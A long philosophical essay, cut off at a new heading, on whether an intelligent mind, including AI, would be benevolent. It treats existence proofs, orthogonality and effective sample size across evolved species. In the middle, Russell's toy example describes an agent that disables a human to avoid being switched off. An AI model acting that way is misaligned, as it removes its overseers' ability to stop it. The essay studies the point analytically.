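# What evolved minds can and cannot show about intelligence and benevolence

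## Four claims about intelligence and benevolence

Humans are the most intelligent animals known, and many of them are kind, sometimes to strangers and to animals of other species. People often conclude from this that an artificial intelligence (AI) much cleverer than any human would be kind too. If they were right, engineers would make machines safer by making them more capable. The underlying idea is much older than computers. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant grounded moral agency in rationality.

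Psychologists have measured how readily people infer morality from intelligence. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies of 3,895 people in Britain. In one study, participants read about a man or a machine that experts had supposedly rated very high or very low in intelligence, then said how moral they expected the agent to be. They expected the intelligent agent to be more moral, whether man or machine. They might only have meant that a clever agent understands moral rules better. So in later studies Myers and Everett told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals, and asked separately about moral competence (knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes) and moral motivation (wanting to help, to be fair and to avoid harm). Participants expected a jump in intelligence to raise both. In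 the final study, the expected rise in motivation was 0.92 standard deviations for the machine and 0.89 for the man, while the expected rise in competence was 1.25 for both. The same participants also expected the smarter agent to be more dangerous, so their belief that it would be more moral was not simply trust.

Some prominent AI researchers also reason from evolved minds, but in different ways. Ilya Sutskever, founder of Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that an AI might come to care about sentient life in general. He pointed to human empathy for animals, which he explained as a by-product of the brain efficiently using the same circuits to model others as it uses to model itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being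 controlled by a less intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). Hinton expects a smart AI to seek survival and control, and he wants developers to build in maternal concern, which he does not expect to arrive with intelligence.

### The four claims

People who make the everyday inference conflate four claims that differ in strength and in the evidence they need. Here I(x) means "x is an intelligent mind" and B(x) means "x is benevolent".

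The possibility claim is that a mind can be both intelligent and benevolent. Its logical form is "possibly, ∃x (I(x) ∧ B(x))", which means that there could be at least one x that is both. A single real case, called an existence proof, is enough to establish it.

The necessity claim is that any intelligent mind must be benevolent: necessarily, ∀x (I(x) → B(x)). It needs an argument that intelligence brings benevolence whatever else is true of the mind, because no number of kind and clever creatures rules out an exception. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) describes two ways philosophers might defend a version of the claim. One is to argue that intelligence and the capacity for moral reasoning depend on each other. The other is to combine moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who accepts a moral judgement is thereby moved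 to act on it. A mind intelligent enough to discover the moral facts would then also be moved to act on them.

The distributional claim is that most intelligent minds are benevolent, or P(B | I) > 1/2, where P(B | I) is the probability that a mind is benevolent given that it is intelligent. The claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies which minds it covers. A well-drawn survey could in principle settle it for living humans, but we can't survey all possible minds, so a claim about them needs a measure, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to minds. People also confuse the distributional claim with a claim about a trend. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to a reader's question headed *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*. They grant that at least some humans do, and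 call this a contingent fact about humans. Even if the trend held for all minds, it would not establish the distributional claim, because the share of benevolent minds could rise with intelligence from only 1% to 5%.

The forecast is that the minds people will build are likely to be benevolent. In symbols, P(B | I, D) is high, where D stands for how people will design, train and select their machines. The forecast needs evidence about those methods and what they produce. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis argues for it in *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Metatrends. He concedes that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is logically coherent, but replies that developers don't pick real AI systems at random from the possible ones; they develop them from human language and feedback, and select for good behaviour. He also argues that intelligence itself leads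 towards morality, a different claim that would need different support.

If the necessity claim is true, the other three are also true, provided that people can build intelligent minds at all. The possibility claim implies none of the others. The distributional claim and the forecast do not imply each other. Benevolent minds could be rare among possible minds but common among the ones people build, because builders aim for benevolence. They could also be common among possible minds but rare among built ones, because builders aim for something else.

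### Intelligence, final goals and benevolence

All four claims depend on what the words mean. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) defines it as the ability to solve problems and attain goals across a wide variety of environments. Neither definition specifies which goals. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately, and that is the right choice here, because if "intelligent" already included good judgement about what to want, the necessity claim would be true by definition and we would learn nothing from it about any machine.

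Bostrom illustrates the point with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be superb at getting what he wants.

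A final goal is something that an agent pursues for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best espresso is on Main Street, and so wants to go to Main Street. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental because it exists only as a result of the desire for espresso and the belief about where to find it. A chain of such desires must start from a desire that serves no further desire, or it would run in a circle or go on forever. Intelligence, in the sense above, is skill in working out the chain.

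*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes so clean a division. It calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But even if intelligence always comes with values, those values need not include anyone else's welfare. An animal that learns only what helps it eat and hide has values in this sense.

Benevolence means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake, as a final goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* shows that altruism, a related idea, requires neither pure motives nor self-sacrifice. A driver who slows down near playing children because she cares about them acts altruistically even if she also fears prosecution. A sick man who gives up a theatre ticket he cannot use sacrifices nothing, but his motive may be purely altruistic. A motive can also be free of self-interest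 without being benevolent, as when a scholar wants *Ulysses* to have good readers because the book deserves them. A machine could likewise be devoted to some object and indifferent to people.

Helpful behaviour is weak evidence of benevolence, because helping often benefits the helper. Vampire bats die if they fail to feed for a couple of days, and bats that have fed regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group. They share more readily with bats that have recently shared with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* presents this as a possible case of reciprocal altruism, the biologist Robert Trivers's term for help that evolves because the recipient is likely to return it. Biologists classify such behaviour by its effect on survival and reproduction, not by what, if anything, the bat wants for its neighbour. Help can also be benevolent even if it evolved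 because it aids reproduction. Natural selection may well have given parents a desire for their children's welfare for its own sake, since parents with that desire leave more descendants. Their love is still benevolent, because the reproductive advantage explains why they have the desire but isn't part of what they want.

This difference matters most for the inference to machines. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits has no reason to continue once the other side has nothing to offer and cannot retaliate, and a machine far more capable than people might be in that position. Diamandis predicts this conditional kind of cooperation when he writes that a highly capable agent would conclude, because it is smart and not because it is nice, that trust and trade beat conflict.

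Real concern for others is also limited in scope, often narrowly. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a game in which each player held ten units of money and could give any number to a partner, who received double. Players gave more to partners from their own country than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality. The gap was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries, though small, at 0.22 standard deviations on average. It was about as large when choices were private, which is evidence against the explanation that players merely wanted to look good to compatriots. But players also expected compatriots to be more generous, so part of the gap may reflect those expectations rather than greater concern.

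"Benevolent" is therefore incomplete without "towards whom". Patel raised a version of this problem with Sutskever, suggesting that if AIs are sentient, they may come to vastly outnumber humans, and most of the life that an AI caring about sentient life would care about would then be other machines. Under the everyday inference, the machine would be kind to humans, even though they would not belong to its family, group or kind.

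### The known minds and the possible ones

The evidence for all this comes from one species that has built advanced technology, its relatives among the apes and other mammals, and a few distant lineages with complex behaviour. Crows and parrots are the best-known of these distant lineages. Their brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams, against about 400 for a chimpanzee, yet according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* their cognitive abilities are on a par with those of great apes. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived around 324 million years ago. Cuttlefish split from the vertebrate line even earlier, over 550 million years ago, and they lack a hippocampus, the structure central to memory in mammals. But *Time in mind* credits them with a form of memory for where and under what conditions they learned something.

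Signs of concern for others also appear across some of the same evolutionary distances. Ravens and dogs both console companions, and *Animal empathy reconsidered* attributes the resemblance between the crow and dog families to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits under similar pressures. Researchers disagree about how similar the traits are. Comparative psychologists commonly assume that a single general intelligence evolved several times and that species differ in how much of it they have. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* questions that assumption. If the critics are right, raven intelligence and chimpanzee intelligence may be different traits.

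Every animal in the collection descends from common ancestors, and natural selection shaped them all. The species are therefore a correlated sample, and their effective sample size (the number of independent cases that would be equally informative) is smaller than the number of species.

The everyday inference extends beyond this collection to minds nobody has met. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman named the larger set "the space of possible minds". Shanahan describes it as including the animals of Earth, any extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind people might build. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) makes the idea more exact by treating each mind as software, and concludes that there are infinitely many minds.

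Within that space, Bostrom argues, all human minds form a small cluster. His example is Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who wrote about totalitarianism, and Benny Hill, the English television comedian. They seem to have almost nothing in common because we judge personality by comparison with other humans. But an observer who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, with the same layers of cortex, types of neuron and chemical messengers. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky draws humanity as a tiny dot on a map of minds. He explains the similarity biologically: members of a species that reproduces sexually cannot differ too much from one another.

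Bostrom uses the picture to introduce the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He expects even an evolved alien to share some of our concerns, such as food, injury and the protection of offspring, and perhaps loyalty to a group if its species were social. An artificial mind need not share any of these concerns. He suggests that it could be highly intelligent and have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

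## What a single case proves

Most people have met someone both clever and kind, and one such person is enough to prove that a mind can be both intelligent and benevolent. Some actual person a is intelligent and benevolent: I(a) ∧ B(a). Whatever is actual is possible, so possibly ∃x (I(x) ∧ B(x)). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*, most philosophers accept this step from actual to possible. The combination is also physically possible, because an actual person obeys the laws of nature. Whatever is physically possible is possible in the looser senses that philosophers discuss, including logical consistency.

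A single case proves that something is possible, however the case was found. Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at the age of 122, proved that a human being can live that long. Demographers were looking for very old people when they studied her, which would bias an estimate of the average lifespan but doesn't weaken this proof. Nor would it matter if all her relatives had also lived to 122. The only way to reject the proof is to dispute the case itself, as the Russian mathematician Nikolay Zak did in 2018 when he argued that Calment's daughter had taken over her identity. Someone who thinks all human kindness is disguised self-interest disputes the possibility claim in the same way, by denying that the examples are real kindness. Further examples help only by making it less likely that they have all been misdescribed.

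One case can also refute a claim. If even one intelligent mind lacks benevolence, then it is false that any intelligent mind must be benevolent. The psychologist Steven Pinker grants in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that history has produced the occasional despot and psychopathic killer. Some of them were clever. In 2000 an English jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of murdering fifteen of his patients. He had qualified in medicine and concealed the killings for years, which took skill at planning and at finding means to ends.

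How much Shipman refutes depends on whom the benevolence is supposed to cover. He is a plain exception to "any intelligent mind cares about the people who depend on it". But he also had a wife and four children, and his crimes do not prove that he cared about none of them. To refute "any intelligent mind cares about somebody", we would need a clever person with no concern for anyone at all, which is much harder to establish from behaviour. (How often callousness occurs at different levels of intelligence is a separate matter, and one case is silent on it.)

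A defender of the necessity claim can also narrow it, perhaps to minds far more intelligent than any human, where there are no cases to test it. Pinker does something similar with the desire for power when he attributes despots to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. A narrowed claim may well be true, but it needs some support besides the wish to avoid a counterexample.

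### A billion design choices

Yudkowsky argues that universal claims about minds are doubtful even before anyone finds an exception. In Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, he supposes that designing a mind involves at least a billion binary choices, which would allow at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, a number with about 301 million digits. Each design is a chance for "every possible mind has property P" to be false and for "at least one possible mind has property P" to be true. He makes the same argument with a trillion bits in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*.

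If we read "chances" literally, the argument looks overwhelming. Let N be the number of designs, and suppose each has a small probability ε of lacking P, independently of the others. The probability that every design has P is then (1 − ε)^N, or roughly e^(−εN). Even if ε were one in 10^1,000,000, εN would still have about 300 million digits, so the universal claim would almost certainly be false.

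But the designs are not independent. There are infinitely many whole numbers divisible by four, and one short proof shows that all of them are even. Some claims about minds can be proved in the same way. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If minds are programs, then no mind can do this, even if there are 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. The philosophical arguments for the necessity claim are also meant to cover every design, by finding something about intelligence or moral facts that holds for all of them. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that such an argument is sound should give the necessity claim at least a 10% chance of being true, however many designs are possible.

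The count also assumes that the billion choices can be combined freely. Many combinations might produce nothing that thinks, and many others might differ only in details that don't affect what the mind wants. The designs also may not be equally likely. Their probabilities don't matter for a strictly universal claim, since even an improbable exception refutes it, but they matter a great deal for any claim about most minds. Yudkowsky allows for this, saying that most designs may share some property and that someone who dislikes the property can perhaps find a special design without it.

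Every intelligent mind could be benevolent, even if the space of possible minds is enormous. But the burden of proof is on anyone who makes such a claim. They need a reason that applies to every possible design, and a long list of kind and clever people doesn't provide one.

### The conditions that come with a case

An existence proof shows that a combination of traits is possible, but not that it would still be possible with one trait replaced by its opposite. Most kind and clever people grew up with their own kin, so we know that a mind can be intelligent, benevolent and raised by kin. We can drop any of these traits and the claim stays true, so we also know that a mind can be intelligent and benevolent. But these people don't support the further claim that a mind can be intelligent and benevolent without being raised by kin.

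On a flat surface, a triangle can have three equal sides and three equal angles, so it follows that a triangle can have three equal sides. It doesn't follow that a triangle can have three equal sides and unequal angles, and on a flat surface none can. The two properties always go together there, but you can't tell whether they must by looking at one equilateral triangle, or even a thousand.

Another case can show that a condition isn't required for intelligence and benevolence. Adopted children also grow up clever and kind, so upbringing by genetic relatives isn't necessary. But they still have human brains, descend from ancestors that natural selection shaped, and spend years depending on adults and living among people about as powerful as themselves. Studying more humans can't show that all these conditions are unnecessary.

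The alternative is to argue from similarity. In *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, the philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes (2023) restates an account of how people know about possibilities that have never come about. You know that your wooden table can break, although it never has, because you know of another wooden table that did. You infer from the broken table that any wooden table can break, and therefore that yours can. This inference assumes that nature is uniform, meaning that similar things have similar powers and weaknesses. It also requires a similarity that is relevant to the possibility in question, which Roca-Royes calls an epistemic anchor, as being wooden is for being breakable.

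Roca-Royes gives an example of a bad inference. Her neighbour is human and came from a particular sperm and egg. Malala Yousafzai is also human, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Malala could have come from that sperm and egg, because being human is no basis for inferring that someone could have had a particular origin. Roca-Royes's method leaves other questions undecided, such as whether iron could be transparent or cows naturally purple, because the present evidence gives no basis for an answer.

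The inference from kind humans to kind machines has the same form. Humans are intelligent and can be kind; the machine is intelligent; so the machine can be kind. This works if human kindness depends on intelligence, or on something else the machine shares. If it depends on the hormones and brain circuits with which mammals look after their young, the machine may share our intelligence but lack what makes us kind. Sutskever suggests that empathy comes from using the same circuits to model oneself and others, which an artificial system might also do because it is efficient. Examples of empathetic people aren't enough to show whether he is right, because that depends on what causes empathy.

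Philosophers also disagree about how far such reasoning extends. Hawke (2017), in *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?*, defends a view in the spirit of Peter van Inwagen, who accepts that we know many everyday possibilities but doubts that we can justify claims far removed from them. Hawke's version severely limits how far an ordinary person can reasonably believe "exotic" possibility claims. The claim that a benevolent machine much cleverer than any human is possible might count as exotic, but so might the same claim about a sand-counting machine, so this kind of scepticism doesn't support one claim over the other.

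Wallner (2023) argues in *The Problem of Modal Epistemic Friction, Similarity, Essence and Induction* that Roca-Royes's account also faces a problem already raised against rival accounts. To remedy it, he and Anand Vaidya had proposed supplementing each account with a theory of how we know the essences of things, meaning what a thing must be like to be that thing at all. Roca-Royes thinks this gets the order wrong, since we are surer that tables can break than we are of anything about their essences. On either view, the practical difficulty for machines is that someone has to say what kindness depends on before they can say that a very different mind could have it.

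### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have used pairs of existence proofs for decades. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. Afterwards H.M. could repeat a short string of digits normally but could not form lasting memories of new events. Around 1970 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient with the opposite problem, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. Neuropsychologists call such a pair, in which each patient has an ability the other lacks, a double dissociation.

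Suppose one patient has lost ability B but kept ability A. This might be only because B is harder, and any general damage to the brain might destroy the harder ability first. A second patient who has lost A but kept B rules out that explanation, because it can't account for both cases.

Many neuropsychologists also inferred that the two abilities belong to separate systems in the brain, but this further inference is disputed. In 1995 David Plaut published simulations in which he damaged an artificial neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage elsewhere did the reverse, although the network had no separate module for either kind of word. Damage can therefore impair either of two abilities more than the other even when both rely on one system.

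H.M. and K.F. grew up with both abilities and each lost one later, so their cases prove that each ability can survive damage to the other, but leave open whether either could develop alone. Conditions present from birth come closer to testing that. In Boing Boing's *Smart Bombs* (2009), Pinker mentions people with intellectual disabilities who speak so fluently that others notice nothing wrong, including a child with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. This is one half of a dissociation between language and general intelligence, and even this half is contested. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that language in Williams syndrome develops along an unusual path and is not simply the normal ability left intact.

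A callous doctor and a kind person with a severe intellectual disability together form a double dissociation between intelligence and benevolence: a human can have a high level of either trait without a high level of the other. It doesn't follow that the two traits depend on separate parts of the brain, or that kindness could develop in something that never had a human brain.

### Women, orangutans and the desire for power

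Pinker has used an existence proof against the fear that intelligent machines will want to take over. He told Big Think that we know high intelligence can exist without megalomaniacal or genocidal tendencies because there is an advanced form of intelligence that tends not to have them: "they're called women". One intelligent woman with no wish to dominate anyone is enough to refute the claim that intelligence always brings that wish. Pinker's "tends" is a stronger claim, about how common these traits are among women, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

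In a 2015 essay, Steven Pinker complains that many forecasters never consider that AI might "naturally develop along female lines", able to solve problems and uninterested in domination. This is possible, but being confident of it would require an argument that a machine will resemble women in whatever respect matters. Being female also does not reliably make even our close relatives unaggressive. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* found that in 85% of the cases where female bonobos banded together against another bonobo, the victim was male.

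The bonobo study also reports that such attacks sometimes caused severe injuries, and that males sometimes stayed away from the rest of the community for weeks.

Pinker argues that an intelligent machine need not want power, because goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". His argument also implies, though he doesn't say so, that the machine need not care about anyone's well-being. It could have no wish to dominate people and still be completely indifferent to them.

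The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and that female orangutans do not seek dominance. They acknowledged that male elephants often fight for dominance and that male orangutans occasionally fight over females, and concluded that the drive to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence.

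In an online exchange about the article, LeCun simplified the example, citing a lack of domination behaviour in "non-social animals, such as orangutans". That version is wrong about the males. According to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, flanged males, the adults with large cheek pads, are hostile whenever they meet, and on Sumatra a dominant one can keep a fertile female almost entirely to himself for weeks. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* (Knott, Scott and colleagues, 2019) describes forced copulation as particularly prevalent in orangutans. It also concludes that a male probably killed a four-month-old infant that disappeared in Borneo when its mother lost part of her foot, though this was the only known or suspected infant death in over 30 years of research at the site. According to *No More Sneaking Around*,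 the book *Demonic Males* even used orangutans to support the opposite lesson, that men inherited a propensity for violence from an ancestor shared with the other great apes.

The existence proof still holds, because a single female orangutan is enough for it. But as LeCun himself notes, she lives mostly alone and so has few others to dominate. That isn't true of machines that work among millions of people.

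The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun and Zador with an existence proof of his own, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximise its reward. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best policy is to press the button, although nobody gave it a desire for power or survival. Zador compared this to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but neither natural nor likely. LeCun said that only a foolish designer would leave out the safeguards.

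Both sides could be right. The orangutan proves that an intelligent animal can lack a drive to dominate, and the coffee robot proves that an agent can disable people without such a drive. Russell's example also depends on particular conditions, including a single fixed goal and a button the robot can press without penalty. He and LeCun disagree about how closely real machines will match those conditions, and neither example is evidence about that.

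### Solitary octopuses

Some biologists think that animals became intelligent mainly by living in groups, where they had to cooperate, compete and deceive. Octopuses are the standard counterexample to the claim that this is the only route to intelligence. They use tools and solve problems, and observers have seen some play, yet most live alone and many die after breeding once. If intelligence did require a social past, one might hope that concern for others came with it.

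Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that species living on or near the seabed had larger brains, by an estimated 0.58 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). Sociable species did not have larger brains (estimate −0.26, interval −0.60 to 0.17). At least 21 of the 79 species sometimes eat members of their own species. Basava and colleagues do not claim that seabed life caused the larger brains, and brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence.

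The existence proof doesn't depend on the correlation. One octopus that solves problems and lives alone shows that flexible, complex behaviour does not require group life. It does not show that a solitary species can evolve human-level intelligence, which no octopus has. Nor does living alone prove that an octopus is indifferent to others. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against treating an octopus's mind as a smaller version of a human one, which makes it even harder to say what an octopus cares about. The octopus is also a product of natural selection, like every other animal, and has to feed itself and avoid predators.

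### Mother and baby

Hinton's example of a mother controlled by her baby involves both control and concern. It proves that a less intelligent being can get a more intelligent one to serve its needs, at least in some matters and for some years. If this is the only such case, as Hinton believes, the proof is just as strong, but it is harder to tell which features of the case are essential.

Hinton has listed some of those features. In an interview for TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts, that hormones reward a mother for nurturing, and that she can't bear the sound of her baby crying. A columnist at TechCentral.ie called the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. The argument works as well with fathers and adoptive parents, so it doesn't require the parent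 to be female or genetically related to the child. But these parents still have the nervous system of a species whose young die without care. The baby's control is also narrow, since it can summon its mother but can't choose where the family lives. And the gap in intelligence closes as the child grows up, whereas a machine might pull further ahead of people every year.

Maternal instincts do not always protect the baby. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, Hinton considered a "rogue mother" who wants to harm the baby, and suggested that other AI mothers might keep her under control. Entrepreneur reported that he told his audience in 2025 that he did not know how to build maternal instincts into a machine.

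One way to find out which conditions matter is to build a case without them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes an attempt at this in a tiny simulated world where people get thirsty and a neural network can either bring them water or earn reward from a task of its own. Balogh first proves that if neither the network's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the person, relabelling which outcomes are harmful doesn't change what the network learns. So any concern for the person has to come from outside that objective.

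Balogh's design combines a fixed definition of harm, a learned measure of which actions are acceptable, and a veto on unacceptable ones. A "mother" network trains a "child" network and is then removed. In 486 test episodes across the water world and a second world where the child chooses what to say, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm, no matter how large the rewards for their own tasks became.

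Unlike Hinton's example, this existence proof does not depend on hormones, kinship or natural selection. But its guarantees hold only for worlds specified in advance and only while the veto stays protected, and a network restrained by a veto need not care about anyone for their own sake. Balogh also did not test a child network more capable than its mother, so the experiment leaves out the feature that made Hinton's example interesting.

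## Why many related cases do not give a frequency

Hinton could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Cases of intelligence together with kindness are much easier to find, since they include billions of people and perhaps some apes, elephants and crows. But these cases are not a survey of intelligent minds, so they do not show that most such minds are benevolent.

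To estimate how common a trait is, we need a defined population, a known way of drawing cases from it, and enough independent cases. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest mailed about ten million mock ballots, received more than two million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would become president. Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken names largely from telephone directories and car registrations, at a time when many poorer voters had neither a telephone nor a car, and most people who got a ballot never returned it. Another two million replies from the same lists would not have corrected the forecast. The list of kind and clever creatures may be just as unrepresentative of intelligent minds in general. These creatures are also related to one another, so they are not fully independent cases.

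### What correlated cases are worth

Suppose we can measure kindness on a scale and want to know its average in some population. We have n cases, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The average of the n cases then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent cases would have variance σ²/m. If we set the two equal and solve for m, we get the effective sample size:

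n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The value of n_eff ranges from n, when the cases are independent (r = 0), to 1, when they are copies (r = 1). At a correlation of 0.9, a hundred cases are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Collecting more hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.1. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred cases are equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and no number of cases is equivalent to more than ten.

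Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from case to case. If a hundred tourists guess a tower's height after reading the same wrong figure in a guidebook, their individual mistakes largely cancel out, but the guidebook's mistake stays in the average.

The right value of r depends on the population we are asking about. A hundred people picked at random from all living humans are a hundred independent cases if the question is how kind humans are. If the question is how kind intelligent species are, they count as little more than one case, because they all have human brains and a common human history. If the question is about all possible minds, even dogs and ravens aren't fully independent of us, because they share a good deal with us too. Nobody has measured r for benevolence, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many independent cases we have, but it does show that a long list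 of cases can contain very few independent ones.

### Species on a family tree

Some species are more closely correlated than others. A chimpanzee, for example, has more in common with a human than with a crow. In *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation*, the statistician Cécile Ané (2008) worked out how much information a sample of species gives when we know their family tree. In her main model, a trait such as body size drifts at random along every branch. When a lineage splits, both daughter lineages start from the same value and then drift separately. Two species are therefore highly correlated if they split recently and uncorrelated if they split at the root of the tree.

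Ané applied this to data on flower diameter in 25 plant species. In this model, the diameter in their common ancestor is also the expected average among the descendants. The 25 species gave only as much information about it as 5.54 independent species would, and the confidence interval was more than twice as wide as it would have been for 25 unrelated species. A tree of 49 mammals had an effective sample size of only 6.11. On both trees, 15 well-chosen species gave nearly as much information about the ancestor as the full set.

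She also proved that there is a ceiling:

n_eff ≤ kT/t

Here k is the number of branches that leave the root, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the time from the root to the present. All the information that living species carry about the ancestor came through those k branches. Drift adds variance v per unit of time, so if we could measure the trait in each branch at time t after the root, we would have k independent values, each with variance vt, and their average would have variance vt/k. The living species can't give a better estimate than that. An estimate from a single species has variance vT, so the whole collection is worth at most vT divided by vt/k, or kT/t, independent species. If the tree splits in two at the root and the next split comes a quarter of the way to the present, the ceiling is 2 × 4 = 8, however many species we measure.

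It is also hard to estimate how far one unusual lineage has moved away from the rest. Three of the 25 plants belong to Rafflesiaceae, a family of parasites with gigantic flowers. Ané found an effective sample size of only 2.72 for estimating the size of the jump on their branch. Humans are also a single lineage with an extreme trait.

Related species can tell us more about relationships between traits. Ané proved that if two traits both vary and drift along the tree, we can estimate how one changes with the other as precisely as we like by adding species. Each pair of sister species provides separate evidence, because the two have evolved independently of other pairs since they split. With enough pairs, biologists could learn whether the more intelligent species tends to be the kinder one, even if they never learned how kind the average species is. That would be evidence of a trend among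 animals, not of the share of intelligent minds that are benevolent.

The effective size of a sample depends on what we want to learn from it. Krzysztof Bartoszek (2018), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, objects that Ané's number measures only how much we know about the average. He proposes another, based on how much of each species' trait we could not have predicted from the other species. For a hundred cases with a correlation of 0.9, his formula gives about 11, while the formula for the average gives 1.1. In *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (2018), Bartoszek notes that when selection pulls a trait quickly towards some best value, the influence of shared ancestry fades sooner and species count as more independent. If kindness evolves that way, animals are a better sample than Ané's figures suggest, though they may be a worse one if it changes slowly.

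### Traits that arose once

All mammals have three bones in the middle ear and mammary glands that produce milk, and no other animals have either trait. The thousands of living mammal species inherited both traits from common ancestors, so together they count as only one case, which is poor evidence that ear bones have anything to do with milk.

The biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015 that common statistical tests still tend to report a significant association in cases like this. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell explained why in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (2018). Let b be the length of the branch on which both traits appeared, and L the total length of all the branches in the tree. If each trait arose once, at a random point and independently of the other, the probability that both landed on that branch is (b/L)². If one trait always brings the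 other with it, the probability is b/L. The data therefore favour the second hypothesis by a factor of L/b. For a branch that makes up 1% of the tree, the factor is 100. If we add species until L doubles, and the pattern still holds, the factor rises to 200, although neither trait has evolved again.

Uyeda and colleagues think the test has some justification. If someone had picked two traits without knowing where they occur, it would be a real coincidence for both to appear on one branch and never change again. But biologists usually know where traits occur before they test them, and they are drawn to traits that distinguish a group. Likewise, anyone who wonders whether intelligence brings kindness has picked two traits they had already noticed in the same species.

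There is some disagreement about exactly what goes wrong. Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, simulated a hundred trees, gave both traits to every species in one large group and to none outside it, and found that the usual comparison put an average weight of 92.5% on the model in which the traits depend on each other. They attribute this to the models being compared, which assume that traits change at the same rates throughout the tree. When they added a model in which the traits are independent but the rates vary, support for the false connection fell drastically. This repair is useful, but it only removes unjustified confidence, and the test still has only one event as evidence. *Evolutionary sample size and consilience in phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2021) recommends designing studies around independent changes and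 looking for support in other fields, such as developmental biology.

One-off events also weaken Ané's encouraging result about relationships between traits, which assumes that traits drift steadily. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two unrelated traits in two groups of species, with a single large jump on the branch leading to one group. The larger the jump, the more often standard methods, including those that correct for ancestry, found a connection between the traits. In *Characterizing and mitigating confounding by unreplicated evolutionary events in phylogenetic regression*, Wang, Edge and colleagues (2025) propose a further correction that removes the deepest divisions in the tree. When they tried it on gene activity in cichlid fishes, it probably reduced the number of false findings.

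Human-level intelligence is a one-off event of this kind. Among living species, only ours has it, and we have it alongside language, long childhoods and kindness to strangers. All eight billion people inherited this combination from the same ancestors.

### From one case to a share

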